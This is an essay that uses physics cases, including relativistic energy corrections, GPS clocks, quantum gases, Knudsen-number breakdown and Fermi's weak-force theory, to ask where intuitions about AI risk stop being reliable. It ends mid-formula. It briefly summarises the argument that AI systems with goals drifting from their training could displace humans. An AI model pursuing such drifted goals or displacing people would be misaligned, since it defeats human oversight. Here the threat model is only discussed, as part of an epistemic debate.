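# How physics finds where an approximation fails, and whether AI has an equivalent

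## Why ask where intuition about AI stops being reliable?

Theories in physics are usually accurate only within limits, and physicists can often say roughly where those limits are. Newton's laws, for example, give accurate answers for cars, bridges and most planets but badly wrong ones for objects moving close to the speed of light. People also have intuitions about artificial intelligence (AI), meaning they judge what is plausible from experience, without an explicit model or calculation. There is no agreed way to say where those intuitions stop being reliable.

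The gap matters in a recurring dispute about very capable AI. One person hears an argument that such systems would bring disaster on humanity and rejects it because they find the conclusion absurd. Another replies that relativity and quantum mechanics seemed absurd too. A third answers that physicists also worked out where common sense fails and where it still holds.

People have argued much like this in print. The economist Bryan Caplan (2017) called the fear that AI will soon end the world "fanciful" and bet against Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known people who hold it. Caplan paid $100 upfront, because a payment after the world ended would be worthless to Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI has not ended the world by the start of 2030. Neil Chilson, in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* (2026), called the thesis of a book by Yudkowsky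 and Nate Soares "an extraordinary claim" that needs extraordinary evidence, though he also attacks its premises.

On the other side, the philosopher David Papineau wrote in *The tyranny of common sense* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2006) that everyday intuitions are often just bad old theories in disguise. Everyone once found it obvious that the heavens circle the earth each day and that the heart is the seat of the soul. Scott Alexander raised the same objection against himself in *Absurdity Bias, Neom Edition*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He had mocked Neom, a Saudi plan for a skyscraper as long as Ireland, mainly for being absurd, and he admitted that many people find his worries about AI absurd too.

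### The Moorean argument

It can be reasonable to reject an argument because of its conclusion. In what philosophers call a Moorean argument, one rejects a premise because the conclusion it leads to is less believable than the premise's denial.

The name comes from the British philosopher G. E. Moore. In *Proof of an External World*, Moore (1939) set out to prove that things exist outside our minds. He held up his two hands, said "Here is one hand" and "here is another", and declared the proof complete. He conceded that he could not prove his hands were there, because he would have to prove that he was not dreaming, and he could not even list all his evidence for being awake. He insisted that he still knew his hands were there, and that a person can know things without being able to prove them.

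William Lycan explains Moore's reasoning in *Moore Against the New Skeptics* (2001). Suppose a philosopher offers a logically valid argument that time is unreal. If time is unreal, Moore did not have breakfast before lunch. Validity means only that nobody can consistently accept all the premises and deny the conclusion, so Moore must give up either a premise or his belief about breakfast, and logic does not settle which. He therefore compares how plausible they are. He remembers having breakfast first, and he is far surer of that than of a premise such as "temporal modes are monadic properties of events", which means roughly that an event is past or future in itself and not in relation to anything else. He can reject the argument without finding the false premise and, Lycan adds, without even knowing exactly what the premises are.

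The same reasoning works with probabilities. If premises together entail a conclusion, they cannot be more likely to all be true than the conclusion is. Someone who gives the conclusion a 1% chance must therefore think it at least 99% likely that one or more premises are false. With three premises, at least one must have at least a 33% chance of being false, even if each looked solid on its own.

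Alexander's *Book Review* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025), on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a short version of the argument about AI. Developers don't really know how to give AI systems specific goals. The systems are quickly getting smarter and may at some point be smarter than humans. Humans displaced chimpanzees and other animals through intelligence, so AI may displace humans. This isn't a strict deduction, but further premises could bring it closer to one. A critic can contest the steps one at a time. Alexander thinks one could reasonably argue that each step might fail or take decades, which could put the danger a century off, though he also thinks it is hard to make the probabilities come out low enough to be reassuring. The Moorean critic doesn't examine the individual steps, but starts from the judgment that the conclusion has, say, a 1% chance of being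 true and infers that one of them must be weak.

The conclusion then depends on the 1% and on how the critic arrived at it. Moore was judging ordinary objects, his own hands. He had made judgments of that sort all his life and would soon have found out if he was bad at them. He also mentions that anyone who suspected one of his hands was artificial could check by coming up and pressing it.

The same judgment is much less reliable under other conditions. In *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* (2013), Susanna Rinard imagines that doctors can make a cancer cure from human hands. You donate yours, and a reliable source tells you that surgeons will replace them with fakes that look and feel exactly the same. You wake up and see what appear to be your hands. Rinard thinks you should believe they are fake, and that seems right. In that hospital, you can't tell a real hand from a replica by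 looking.

So a Moorean argument is strong when it relies on a kind of judgment that is accurate in the conditions being judged. The judgment "that's absurd" may or may not be reliable when it is about machines more capable than any the speaker has dealt with. The critic cannot settle this by pointing out how absurd the conclusion feels, because the reliability of that feeling is in doubt.

### Does it help that relativity seemed absurd?

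Mooreans accept that common sense can be corrected. Lycan grants that explorers and astronomers overturned the belief in a flat, motionless earth, and that physicists and chemists showed a solid granite boulder to be mostly empty space. He denies only that a purely philosophical premise could overturn a common-sense belief.

Thomas Kelly (2008), in *Common Sense as Evidence*, gives what seems to be the best reason for treating science differently. A scientific theory can start out almost unbelievable and still win acceptance, because people can check its surprising predictions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that you give a theory one chance in 10,000, and it implies an observation that you would otherwise expect with one chance in a million. If you then make that observation, you should be about 99% confident of the theory. Kelly sees nothing comparable for speculative metaphysics. For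 example, some philosophers hold that there are no chairs, but nobody expects an observation to confirm this.

Rinard replies that the scientific cases don't rest on observation alone. According to special relativity, whether two events happen at the same time depends on how the observer is moving. The neo-Lorentzian view predicts the same observations but holds that there is one true answer about which events are simultaneous. Physicists prefer relativity because it is simpler, and a preference for simpler theories is a philosophical assumption. If that assumption can help overturn common sense, nobody can dismiss an argument just because parts of it are theoretical.

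The argument about AI does not fit neatly on either side of this disagreement. People can test some of its premises, such as the claim that AI systems are improving quickly. But its last step is about what much smarter systems would do, and nobody can confirm that in the way Kelly describes until such systems exist. People were justified in trusting relativity over their intuition only after it had passed tests, so its success does not justify doing the same for an untested conclusion.

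Examples of failed intuition also have a selection problem. Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, claimed that over the last few centuries people who cried "Absurd!" about the future did worse than if they had said "I don't know". One commenter quoted Carl Sagan's remark that people laughed at Columbus and the Wright brothers, but also at Bozo the Clown. Another objected that the famous cases are a highly selected sample, and recalled a list of predictions from 1900 of which perhaps half were right or nearly right.

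A rough calculation shows how much Yudkowsky was claiming. Suppose "absurd" means a 1% chance, and forecasts are scored by a standard method, the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. On yes-or-no questions, calling things absurd then scores worse than giving everything even odds only if more than about 15% of the "absurd" things come true. Yudkowsky offered no count of how many do, and the objection about selection seems good.

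His post is more useful on the conditions under which absurdity misleads. One is that a calculation from known laws contradicts the surface impression, as when someone who knows only that things fall meets a helium balloon. Another is that people hold on to the impression in the face of good abstract evidence. The last is that the surface regularities do not stay stable over the range in question, which he thinks is the normal situation for forecasts fifty years ahead. He did not conclude that anything goes: to the best of his knowledge, none of the twentieth century's surprises broke the law of conservation of energy, which physicists already had in 1850. (A commenter pointed out that nuclear reactions do break the 1850 version, and that physicists kept the law by counting mass as a form of energy.)

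We can't give up intuitive judgment entirely either. Alexander imagines carefully calculating that Neom would cost ten times its budget. The calculation assumes that the Saudis can't build for a tenth of what everyone else pays. He could investigate that too, but then he would be assuming that they have no secret construction technology, and so on. At some point we stop because the remaining doubt seems too silly to pursue, but we still need to know when it is safe to stop.

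### What physicists mean by a limit

The physicist Sean Carroll complains in Discover that people think of theories as simply right or wrong. He notes that Newtonian gravity works well for flying a rocket to the Moon, but black holes require general relativity, and the birth of the universe requires a quantum theory of gravity. Our ignorance about one thing, such as consciousness, does not imply that everything else we think we know might be wrong. A few terms that require little physics make this way of thinking more exact.

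An **approximation** is a description that people use because it is simpler, though they know it is slightly wrong. A town map, for example, treats the ground as flat.

The **tolerance** is the size of error that a user of an approximation can accept. Over ten kilometres, the flat map's error in distances along the ground is less than a centimetre, too small for a cyclist to notice. But over the same ten kilometres, the earth's surface drops about eight metres below a straight line that starts out level. A surveyor who sights along such a line to dig a canal, and needs heights correct to a centimetre, can treat the earth as flat for only about 350 metres.

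The **domain of validity** is the range of conditions in which a theory, rule or judgment is accurate to a stated tolerance. The domain of "the ground is flat" is the whole town for the cyclist but only a few streets for the surveyor. We can't say where an approximation fails without saying how much error is acceptable.

**Scale separation** is a large gap between the scale of a description and the scale of the details it leaves out. In a newspaper photograph, a face several centimetres wide is made of dots a fraction of a millimetre across, so a reader can describe the face and ignore the dots. This gets harder under a magnifying glass, because the dots are no longer small compared with the part of the face in view.

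An **effective theory** leaves out finer detail, and physicists expect it to be accurate only over a limited range of scales. A plumber's rules for pressure and flow are like this. The rules work without describing molecules because a household pipe is tens of millions of times wider than a water molecule. They would fail in a channel a few molecules wide.

A **successor theory** is a more accurate theory that replaces an older one outside the older theory's domain and explains why the older theory worked within it. A globe does this for a flat map. It gives the right distance from London to Tokyo, and simple geometry shows that a small patch of a large sphere is nearly flat. Relativity does the same for common sense about time. Rinard suggests that even "Andrew and I are brushing our teeth at the same time" conflicts with relativity if the speaker means "at the same time" absolutely. Perhaps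 it does, but at everyday speeds the discrepancy is far too small to notice.

Intuitive judgments can also have domains of validity, and in mathematics the boundary can be exact. Rinard mentions the thought that there are more positive integers than even ones, which seems undeniable but is false by the usual definition of size for infinite collections. Every positive integer can be paired with its double, 1 with 2, 2 with 4 and so on, with nothing left over on either side, so the two collections are equally large. The intuition that a whole has more members than a part of it is correct for every finite collection, and people had only ever handled finite ones. AI has no mature theory that shows where intuition stops being reliable, and whether that limit must therefore stay unknown is a further question.

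### Three things "intuition about AI" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three different judgments, and the evidence for each is of a different kind.

One kind of intuition about AI is a prediction of what a present system will do. For example, someone about to give a chatbot a spreadsheet has a sense of whether it will add up the columns correctly. This kind is the easiest to test, because researchers can collect people's predictions, run the system and count the errors separately for each kind of task. Alexander recommends much the same exercise for judgments of absurdity in general. If the things you call 1% likely happen a third of the time, you are dismissing things too early.

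Another intuition is the judgment that a system's output is right, as when a patient reads an AI system's explanation of a blood test and finds it convincing. Researchers can measure errors here too, but only when they have the correct answer from another source, as they can for arithmetic or a medical case with a known diagnosis. The correct answer is much harder to get for work that no available expert can check. Being able to predict a system's behavior also doesn't necessarily make someone able to judge its output. For example, a user may know that a chatbot sometimes invents references and still be unable to spot the invented one.

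The dispute about disaster concerns what systems far more capable than today's would be like. Nobody can run those systems and count their errors, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it comes from old predictions about AI that can now be checked. Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that around 2005, people told Yudkowsky and Soares that nobody would ever be stupid enough to let an AI access the internet. Developers later did so routinely. The prediction was clearly wrong, but it was about how people would behave, and it is only one case, which Alexander picked because it aged so badly.

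Other evidence comes from how people have handled alarming claims in general. Alexander thinks most of us, himself included, assume a claim is false when it is not obviously true and would, if true, change everything in inconvenient ways. He argues that without this habit, societies would have upended themselves dozens of times over disasters that never came, and overpopulation is his clearest example. But the habit also let them drift into COVID while the media called a pandemic speculative. Two examples are too few to show how often the habit leads people astray, and neither is about AI.

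Yudkowsky and Soares rely on an analogy with evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans invented contraception and monasteries. They think no sensible person would have predicted beforehand that the result could stray so far from the target, and that people are now likely to underestimate in the same way how far an AI system's goals could stray from its training. If the analogy holds, it gives a reason to expect these estimates to be too low, but it doesn't show by how much, and it is a single case from biology. Caplan's bet won't help much either, because if he collects in 2030, that will be only weak evidence about systems built after that.

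## How does a ratio of two scales mark the limit of a theory?

Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object, ½mv², gives an answer for any mass m and any speed v, and nothing in the formula shows which answers are wrong. Physicists can work that out from special relativity, where the energy of motion is

E = mc² × [1/√(1 − v²/c²) − 1]

and c is the speed of light. This looks nothing like Newton's formula. But if v is much smaller than c, one can rewrite the square root as a series of terms that rapidly get smaller:

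E = ½mv² × [1 + ¾(v/c)² + ⅝(v/c)⁴ + …]

The part outside the brackets is Newton's formula, and the terms after the 1 are what it leaves out. The size of the error depends only on v/c. This ratio is a **dimensionless parameter**, a pure number whose size shows how good an approximation is. Such parameters are usually ratios of two quantities of the same kind.

For an airliner at 250 metres per second, the correction to Newton's kinetic energy is about half a part in a trillion. At a tenth of the speed of light it is about 0.75%. At half the speed of light the true energy is 24% above Newton's value, and at nine tenths it is more than three times Newton's value. At that speed the first correction, ¾(v/c)², makes up little more than a quarter of the gap, so adding it no longer gives a good estimate.

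As with the flat map, the limit depends on the tolerance. Newton's formula can be used up to about 11% of the speed of light if a 1% error is acceptable, but only up to about 350 kilometres per second if the error must stay within one part in a million.

### Satellite navigation and a very small tolerance

The satellites of the Global Positioning System (GPS) move at about 4 kilometres per second, so v/c is roughly 0.000013. Newton's physics is accurate enough for most purposes at that speed, but not for the satellites' clocks, as Neil Ashby explained in *Relativity and the Global Positioning System*, a 2002 Physics Today article.

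A moving clock runs slow by about ½(v/c)², which for these satellites is around one part in ten billion. Gravity has a larger effect in the opposite direction, making the satellite clocks run fast by about five parts in ten billion. This effect depends on another small ratio, the difference in gravitational potential between orbit and ground divided by c². Ashby gives the net effect as 4.4645 parts in ten billion. Over the 86,400 seconds of a day, the clocks therefore gain about 38 microseconds, which an Ohio State University explanation splits into 45 gained from gravity and 7 lost to motion.

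A wristwatch with this error would take about 70 years to gain a second. But a GPS receiver works out its position from the travel times of radio signals, which cover 300 metres in a microsecond. Ashby calculates that a day of uncorrected drift would throw positions off by more than 11 kilometres. Keeping errors below a metre requires the clocks to agree to within about 4 nanoseconds, and uncorrected clocks would drift that far in about nine seconds.

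The same engineers ignored other relativistic effects, such as the change in clock rates caused by the tidal pull of the Moon and Sun. That change is less than one part in 10¹⁵, or about three centimetres of error a day.

Before the first GPS satellite launched in 1977, people knew its clock would need a relativistic correction but were unsure of the size and even the direction, so engineers built in an adjustable correction. They ran the clock for three weeks to measure its rate. It ran fast by 4.425 parts in ten billion, within 1% of the calculated value.

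### When do atoms stop behaving like tiny balls?

Quantum mechanics gives every moving particle a wavelength, which is shorter for heavier and faster particles. In a gas or liquid at temperature T, a typical value is the thermal de Broglie wavelength:

λ = h / √(2πmkT)

Here m is the mass of one particle, h is Planck's constant, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The important ratio is λ/d, where d is the typical distance between neighbouring particles. When λ/d is small, the waves barely overlap and we can treat the particles as tiny balls. When it is near one, identical particles no longer act like separate objects.

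Here too the older theory comes out as the first term of a series. For a gas of particles that exert no forces on each other and belong to the class called bosons, as ordinary helium atoms do, the pressure is

P = classical pressure × [1 − 0.18(λ/d)³ + …]

Putting in standard densities gives these values:

| Substance | Wavelength λ (nm) | Spacing d (nm) | λ/d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen gas, 300 K | 0.019 | 3.4 | 0.006 |
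| Liquid nitrogen, 77 K | 0.038 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| Liquid helium, 4.2 K | 0.43 | 0.38 | 1.1 |
| Liquid helium, 2.17 K | 0.59 | 0.36 | 1.7 |

For nitrogen at room temperature, the quantum correction to the pressure is at most about three parts in a hundred million. For liquid helium, the series of corrections is useless because its terms are no longer small. Below 2.17 K, helium becomes a superfluid that flows through very narrow channels without friction, which a theory that treats atoms as tiny balls does not explain.

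The ratio doesn't give the exact temperature of that change because it leaves out the forces between helium atoms, which shift the temperature. Without those forces, the corresponding change would come at λ/d of about 1.38, or roughly 3.1 K.

### Why size alone is the wrong measure

Size is only a rough guide to whether an object needs quantum mechanics or classical physics. Small things usually need quantum mechanics, and classical physics is usually enough for large ones. The University of Vienna's *Metal clumps in quantum state* points out that marbles, stones and dust particles have definite locations and follow predictable paths.

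In 1984 and 1985, John Clarke, Michel Devoret and John Martinis experimented on a circuit made of superconductors, which carry current without resistance, separated by a thin insulating layer. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, in *The Nobel Prize in Physics 2025* (2025), described the system as big enough to hold in the hand. At first, current flowed with no voltage, and a barrier kept the circuit in that state. When the circuit escaped that state, a voltage appeared.

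Heat can push such a circuit over the barrier, but this happens less often as the circuit cools. Within a few hundredths of a degree of absolute zero, further cooling made no difference to how often the circuit crossed. This is expected if the circuit was tunnelling, which means passing through a barrier it lacks the energy to climb. The circuit also absorbed energy only in specific amounts. The relevant ratio here is the energy of random thermal motion to the spacing between the circuit's energy levels. The circuit's width does not enter this ratio directly.

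In *Probing quantum mechanics using nanoparticle Schrödinger cats* (2025), Pedalino, Ramírez-Galindo and colleagues sent clusters of more than 7,000 sodium atoms through three gratings made of laser light. The clusters were about 8 nanometres across, roughly half a million times their quantum wavelength. They produced a striped pattern, as waves do.

The stripes alone were weak evidence of quantum behavior, because classical particles passing through gratings can also leave striped shadows. So the team varied the laser power of the middle grating and measured how the contrast of the stripes changed. The results fitted the quantum prediction and clearly differed from the classical one.

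How far the two predictions differ depends on a ratio r, the distance between gratings (0.98 metres) divided by the Talbot length, which is the distance at which waves behind a grating form an image of it again. The quantum formula has sin(πr) where the classical formula has πr. These are almost equal when r is small, so the classical formula is again a limit of the quantum one. For clusters of 172,000 daltons (a dalton is about the mass of a hydrogen atom), r is about 0.8 and the two terms differ by a factor of more than four. For clusters of a million daltons at the same speed, r is about 0.14 and the terms differ by only 3%.

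Pedalino and colleagues saw stronger stripes with heavier clusters, but could not use the stripes to tell quantum from classical behaviour. They calculate that slowing the clusters from 160 to about 25 metres per second would make the difference visible again, because slower particles have longer wavelengths. A cluster of a given size can therefore be on either side of the limit, depending on its speed.

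### Gas flow and the Knudsen number

Engineers usually calculate the flow of air with the Navier–Stokes equations, which treat a gas as a continuous substance with a density, velocity and temperature at every point. But a gas is made of molecules that fly freely between collisions. The average distance they travel between collisions, called the mean free path, is about 70 nanometres at sea level and around ten centimetres at an altitude of 100 kilometres.

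*Switching criteria for hybrid rarefied gas flow solvers* (Lockerby, Reese and Struchtrup, 2009) defines the Knudsen number as the mean free path divided by "a meaningful characteristic length of the process". Using a car's length, the number for the air around it is about 0.00000002. It is about 0.07 for air in a channel one micrometre wide, and about 0.1 for a metre-wide spacecraft at an altitude of 100 kilometres.

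The more accurate theory here is the Boltzmann equation, which describes how many molecules have each velocity at each place. Frequent collisions keep the velocities close to a standard spread, called equilibrium. In the Chapman–Enskog expansion, physicists write the actual spread as the equilibrium spread plus corrections proportional to the Knudsen number, its square and so on. Equilibrium alone gives the equations for a gas with no viscosity. The first correction adds viscosity and heat conduction, which gives the Navier–Stokes equations. Those equations leave out the later corrections.

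Authors put the boundaries in different places. *Predicting continuum breakdown with deep neural networks* (Xiao, Schotthöfer and Frank, 2022) applies the label "continuum" only to Knudsen numbers below 0.001, while *Learning a generalized Navier-Stokes model beyond the continuum regime* (2026) uses it up to about 0.01. This tenfold difference is not very worrying because the error grows gradually.

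The length used to calculate the Knudsen number is partly arbitrary. Lockerby and colleagues note that for a channel one could use the full height or half of it, which changes the number by a factor of two. A bigger problem is that a single Knudsen number for a whole flow can be small even when the Navier–Stokes equations fail in part of it, because some parts of a flow change over much shorter distances than the object's size. When a vehicle flies much faster than sound, it creates a shock wave in which density and temperature jump within a few mean free paths. The equations can be inaccurate inside the shock even if the vehicle is millions of mean free paths long.

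### How engineers arrived at 0.05

The usual remedy is to calculate a Knudsen number at every point, with a length taken from the flow itself. The gradient-length local Knudsen number is

Kn = (mean free path / Q) × |dQ/dx|

where Q is the density, temperature or speed, and dQ/dx is how steeply it changes with distance. Suppose a gas at 1,000 K gets hotter by 100 K per millimetre and its mean free path is one millimetre. The local number is then 0.1, however large the vehicle is.

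Iain Boyd describes the origin of this measure in *Predicting Breakdown of the Continuum Equations Under Rarefied Flow Conditions* (2003). Graeme Bird had proposed an earlier one for expanding jets of gas, with a cutoff of about 0.04. It failed next to solid surfaces because it was proportional to the flow speed, which falls towards zero there. Boyd and his colleagues compared Navier–Stokes solutions with particle simulations, which follow large numbers of sample molecules and their collisions, and found that the gradient-length number, with a cutoff of 0.05, did better for very fast flows. A flow exceeds that cutoff where density, temperature or speed changes by more than about 5% in one mean free path.

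Wang and Boyd (2002), in *Predicting continuum breakdown in hypersonic viscous flows*, made such a comparison for nitrogen flowing over a sharp cone at about 11 times the speed of sound. They simulated the flow once with the fluid equations and once with particles, and counted the fluid equations as having failed wherever the two results differed by more than 5%. This 5% tolerance is separate from the 0.05 cutoff. At one position near the tip, the fluid equations gave a surface density about 70% too high.

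Wang and Boyd also found that the choice of quantity matters. At one point in the shock, the fluid temperature was about 80% below the particle result. In the fluid solution, the local number based on speed was only 0.006 there, far below the cutoff, while the one based on temperature reached about 0.2. They therefore used the largest of the values for density, speed and temperature. With a cutoff of 0.05, this predicted the failures around the cone well.

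On a more complicated shape, a hollow cylinder that widens into a cone, Wang and Boyd's measure worked fairly well at the shock front and the surface but poorly in the boundary layer, the slower gas near the wall. They call the measure empirical and warn that it may not work as well in other flows.

Engineers still use the cutoff. *An improved numerical simulation methodology for nanoparticle injection through aerodynamic lens systems* (2025) compares the larger of the overall and local Knudsen numbers with 0.05. *Kinetic study of Reaction-Control-Jet Interference in Rarefied Hypersonic Crossflow* (2026) applies the local number to a control jet firing into a fast, thin gas. Even in the densest conditions the paper examines, the jet creates regions that need a particle simulation.

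The fluid equations can remain usable even where the local Knudsen number is high. *Control of deterministic breakdown to turbulence of hypersonic boundary layer* (2026) reports a value of 0.29 in a narrow region beside a wall, compared with 0.002 for the whole flow. The paper uses the size of the smallest eddies as the length, so the 0.05 cutoff does not carry over directly. It still concludes that the turbulence statistics of interest were unlikely to change much, because earlier particle simulations had shown little effect at similar values. Those simulations were of a quite different flow, so they are supporting evidence and not a test of this case.

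### Where the local number does poorly

The local Knudsen number can miss errors at the front of a strong shock if it is calculated from the fluid solution. Boyd found that the Navier–Stokes equations make a shock in argon at ten times the speed of sound much too thin. More than five mean free paths ahead of the shock's centre, the fluid solution shows no change in the gas, but the particle simulation shows that the gas has already begun to change. The local Knudsen number calculated from the fluid solution is therefore zero there, even though the solution is wrong.

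Boyd proposed the reverse test, which uses a particle simulation to detect where the simpler Navier–Stokes equations become safe to use. Those equations imply fixed relations between parts of the heat flow. In a one-dimensional shock, for example, one part must be exactly three times another. The simulation can check whether this holds. The results were promising, but the test requires running the particle simulation first.

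Slow flows in tiny channels cause a different problem. Lockerby and colleagues point out that density and temperature hardly vary in such flows, so the usual local number is close to zero everywhere, even though the gas near the walls is far from equilibrium. They suggested measuring the error more directly:

Kn = |actual stress − Navier–Stokes stress| / |Navier–Stokes stress|

Stress here means the internal friction in the gas. They also define a matching number for heat flow. If only a fluid solution is available, they estimate the actual stress from a more elaborate set of equations. This worked in a channel where the driving force varied from place to place. But for a steady, uniform force the estimate is zero, so this method also fails to detect the layers near the walls. They say the right cutoff depends on how much error the user can accept.

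Other flows need a different ratio. Kara, Yakhot and Ekinci (2017), in *Generalized Knudsen Number for Unsteady Fluid Flow*, consider gas beside an infinitely large oscillating plate. The Knudsen number based on the plate's size is always zero, yet the fluid equations fail if the plate oscillates fast enough. The relevant ratio is between the plate's oscillation period and the time the gas needs to return to equilibrium.

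Meng, Dongari and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond the Knudsen number*, simulated argon between two plates sliding in opposite directions. People usually trust the Navier–Stokes equations at a Knudsen number of 0.01, but in this simulation they missed a significant part of the departure from equilibrium once the plates moved at about the speed of sound. The team proposed comparing the molecular velocities directly with those the equations assume.

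Chemical reactions can also make a continuum description of a gas fail. *Generalized Chapman-Enskog continuum breakdown parameters for chemically reacting flows* (Swaminathan-Gopalan, Subramaniam and Stephani, 2016) derives measures of this breakdown from kinetic theory, the theory of molecular motion behind the Boltzmann equation, with a separate measure for the diffusion of each chemical species. When air hit a sphere at 24 times the speed of sound, oxygen atoms recombined at the surface, and the resulting steep changes in the gas's composition caused the first failure near the wall.

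### The thresholds came from a better theory

Xiao and colleagues explain why these limits are hard to find from a fluid simulation alone. The Navier–Stokes equations are valid when the distribution of molecular velocities is close to a particular form, but a fluid simulation keeps only averages such as density and temperature, so it lacks the information needed to check this. They therefore trained a neural network on velocity distributions from kinetic theory, where the correct label is available, to predict from the averages whether the fluid equations will fail. They say their criterion needs no tunable parameter, but they still have to choose how large a deviation counts as failure.

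Boyd and his colleagues could choose the 0.05 cutoff because they had particle simulations that remained accurate where the fluid equations failed. No one could have derived the ¾ in the energy correction from Newton's laws, which contain no special speed for v to approach. In each case the ratio is easy to calculate, but people learned which ratio to use, and how small it must be, by comparing the old theory with a better one. Someone who has only the old theory can't make that comparison, though physicists have sometimes found a theory's limits before they had a replacement.

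## Can a theory predict where it will fail?

Unlike Newton's laws, which contain no special speed, Enrico Fermi's 1934 theory of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactivity, contains a special energy. Physicists could use that energy to show that the theory must start to fail at some energy below about 600 GeV, even without a better theory to compare it with.

A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and an MeV is a million. Particle physicists use these units for masses as well as energies, since E = mc² converts one into the other. A proton's mass is about 0.94 GeV, or 940 MeV.

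### Building a theory without knowing the details

Physicists would now call Fermi's theory an effective theory. *Bayesian parameter estimation for effective field theories* (Wesolowski, Klco and colleagues, 2016) describes how to build one. Physicists choose the particles that matter at the energies of interest. They also choose the symmetries, which are changes that leave the laws the same, such as rotating the whole experiment. Then they write down every interaction between those particles that the symmetries allow. Each interaction has an unknown constant that represents the effects of the details left out, and physicists estimate these constants from data.

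The list of allowed interactions is infinite, so physicists rank the terms by importance, using powers of E/Λ. E is the energy of the process, and Λ is the **breakdown scale**, the energy at which the corrections become as large as the main result. If E/Λ is 0.1, a term with two powers of it contributes about 1%, and a term with four powers about 0.01%. How many terms physicists keep depends on how much error they can accept.

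Falkowski's *LesHouches lectures on EFT* uses light as an example. At energies far below 1 MeV, about twice the electron's mass, a theory of light in empty space needs only photons. The symmetries rule out the lowest powers of E/Λ, and the first term that lets two photons scatter off each other grows as (E/Λ)⁴. At higher energies, two photons can collide and create an electron and its antiparticle, which a theory of photons alone cannot describe.

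This fits a general rule in *Scattering Observables from Few-Body Densities and Application in Light Nuclei* (2026) that the lightest particles left out of a theory set its breakdown scale. But people can use the rule to calculate that scale only if they already know what they have left out, and Fermi did not know.

### Why Fermi's theory had to fail

*Electroweak Symmetry Breaking in Historical Perspective* (Quigg, 2015) describes how Fermi's theory of the weak force arose. In beta decay, a nucleus emits an electron. If nothing else came out, every electron from a given decay would have the same energy, but James Chadwick showed in 1914 that their energies vary continuously. Wolfgang Pauli suggested in 1930 that an unseen particle carries off the missing energy. Fermi named it the neutrino and built a theory in which a neutron turns into a proton, an electron and a neutrino (strictly an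 antineutrino) at a single point. The photon carries the electromagnetic force, but Fermi did not include a similar particle for the weak force. Quigg considers that a reasonable first step because the weak force has such a short range.

The strength of electromagnetism is a pure number, about 1/137. The strength of Fermi's interaction, G_F, is not a pure number. In particle physicists' units, it is one divided by an energy squared. Physicists get its value from the muon, a heavier relative of the electron that lives for about 2.2 millionths of a second. Pich (1994), in *The Standard Model of Electroweak Interactions*, gives the result as

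G_F = 0.0000117 per GeV² = 1/(293 GeV)²

The muon's mass is only 0.106 GeV, so measuring how long it lives reveals an energy about 2,800 times larger.

To see what happens at high energies, suppose a neutrino hits an electron and the two turn into a muon and another kind of neutrino. Physicists express the chance of this as a cross-section, σ, which is the effective area of the target. In these units, an area is one divided by an energy squared. The chance is proportional to G_F², which is one divided by an energy to the fourth power, so the formula needs an energy squared to make up the difference. Pich gives

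σ ≈ G_F² s/π

where s is the square of the total energy, for an observer who sees the two particles arrive with equal and opposite momentum.

The cross-section therefore keeps growing with energy. But the chance of a reaction can't exceed one, and for this reaction that requires σ to be less than 2π/s, which shrinks with energy. The two meet when s = √2 π/G_F, at a total energy of 617 GeV. Dividing one formula by the other shows how quickly the problem arrives:

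σ / (largest possible σ) = (total energy / 617 GeV)⁴

At 10 GeV, the predicted cross-section is about 0.000007% of the maximum. It is 0.07% at 100 GeV and about 6% at 300 GeV. At 1,000 GeV it is nearly seven times the maximum, which is impossible.

This calculation uses only the first term of the theory. *Neutrino Physics* notes that later terms usually fix such problems, but in Fermi's theory the next terms come out infinite. *Neutrino Physics* also applies a looser limit on the cross-section and gets about 500 GeV for each particle, or roughly 1,000 GeV in total. The choice of criterion therefore changes the figure by less than a factor of two.

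### The W boson was much lighter than 617 GeV

Physicists later gave the weak force a carrier, the W boson. In this newer theory, the strength of the interaction depends on a pure number g, on the W's mass M, and on the momentum q that the particles exchange:

g²/(M² − q²) = (g²/M²) × [1 + q²/M² + …]

When q is much smaller than M, only the first term matters, and it gives an interaction at a single point, as in Fermi's theory. Matching the two theories gives

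G_F/√2 = g²/(8M²), or M = g × 123 GeV

Fermi's constant therefore fixes only the ratio of g to M. A g of 0.1 with a W mass of about 12 GeV would give the same constant as a g of 0.01 with a mass of 1.2 GeV. Pich notes that g should be less than one for calculations in powers of g to work, which puts the W's mass below 123 GeV. Fermi's theory thus gives an upper bound on the energy at which it fails, but not the energy itself.

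Physicists at CERN found the W in 1983, with a mass of about 80 GeV, which makes g about 0.65. This mass is roughly an eighth of the energy at which Fermi's theory starts to give impossible predictions. Near 80 GeV, the predicted cross-section is a tiny fraction of the maximum possible value, so nothing about the prediction looks wrong.

In principle, physicists could have used the correction q²/M² to find where the theory fails earlier. But in muon decay the correction is only about one part in a million, smaller than the uncertainty of 18 parts in a million in the muon lifetime that Pich quotes. The useful estimate came from the new theoretical idea that the weak force and electromagnetism are parts of one force. This idea ties g to the electron's charge, and Pich shows that it puts the W's mass at roughly 100 GeV.

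The theory of photons alone has the same problem. The full theory of electrons and light gives how strongly photons scatter off each other. Someone who measured that strength without knowing about electrons, and assumed that no small pure numbers were involved, would estimate that the photon theory breaks down at around 10 MeV, but the real limit is about 1 MeV. The estimate is too high because photons interact only weakly with electrons, so electrons affect the scattering less than their mass suggests.

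Adding the W stops the cross-section from growing. *Fundamentals of electroweak theory* (2022) calculates that, with the W included, neutrino–electron scattering stays within its limit up to about 10²⁹ GeV. But Pich points out that the chance of producing pairs of W bosons still grows with energy, as the cross-section did in Fermi's theory. Physicists could cancel that growth by adding another carrier, the Z boson, and experimenters first saw signs of the Z in 1973. Checking only neutrino–electron scattering would have made the theory seem safe at almost any energy.

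### Estimating the limit from how fast the corrections shrink

G_F is the constant in front of a single term. When physicists can calculate several terms, they can also see how fast the terms shrink, which gives a better estimate of the breakdown scale. Melendez, Wesolowski and Furnstahl (2018), in *Bayesian truncation errors in chiral effective field theory*, write the prediction for some quantity X as

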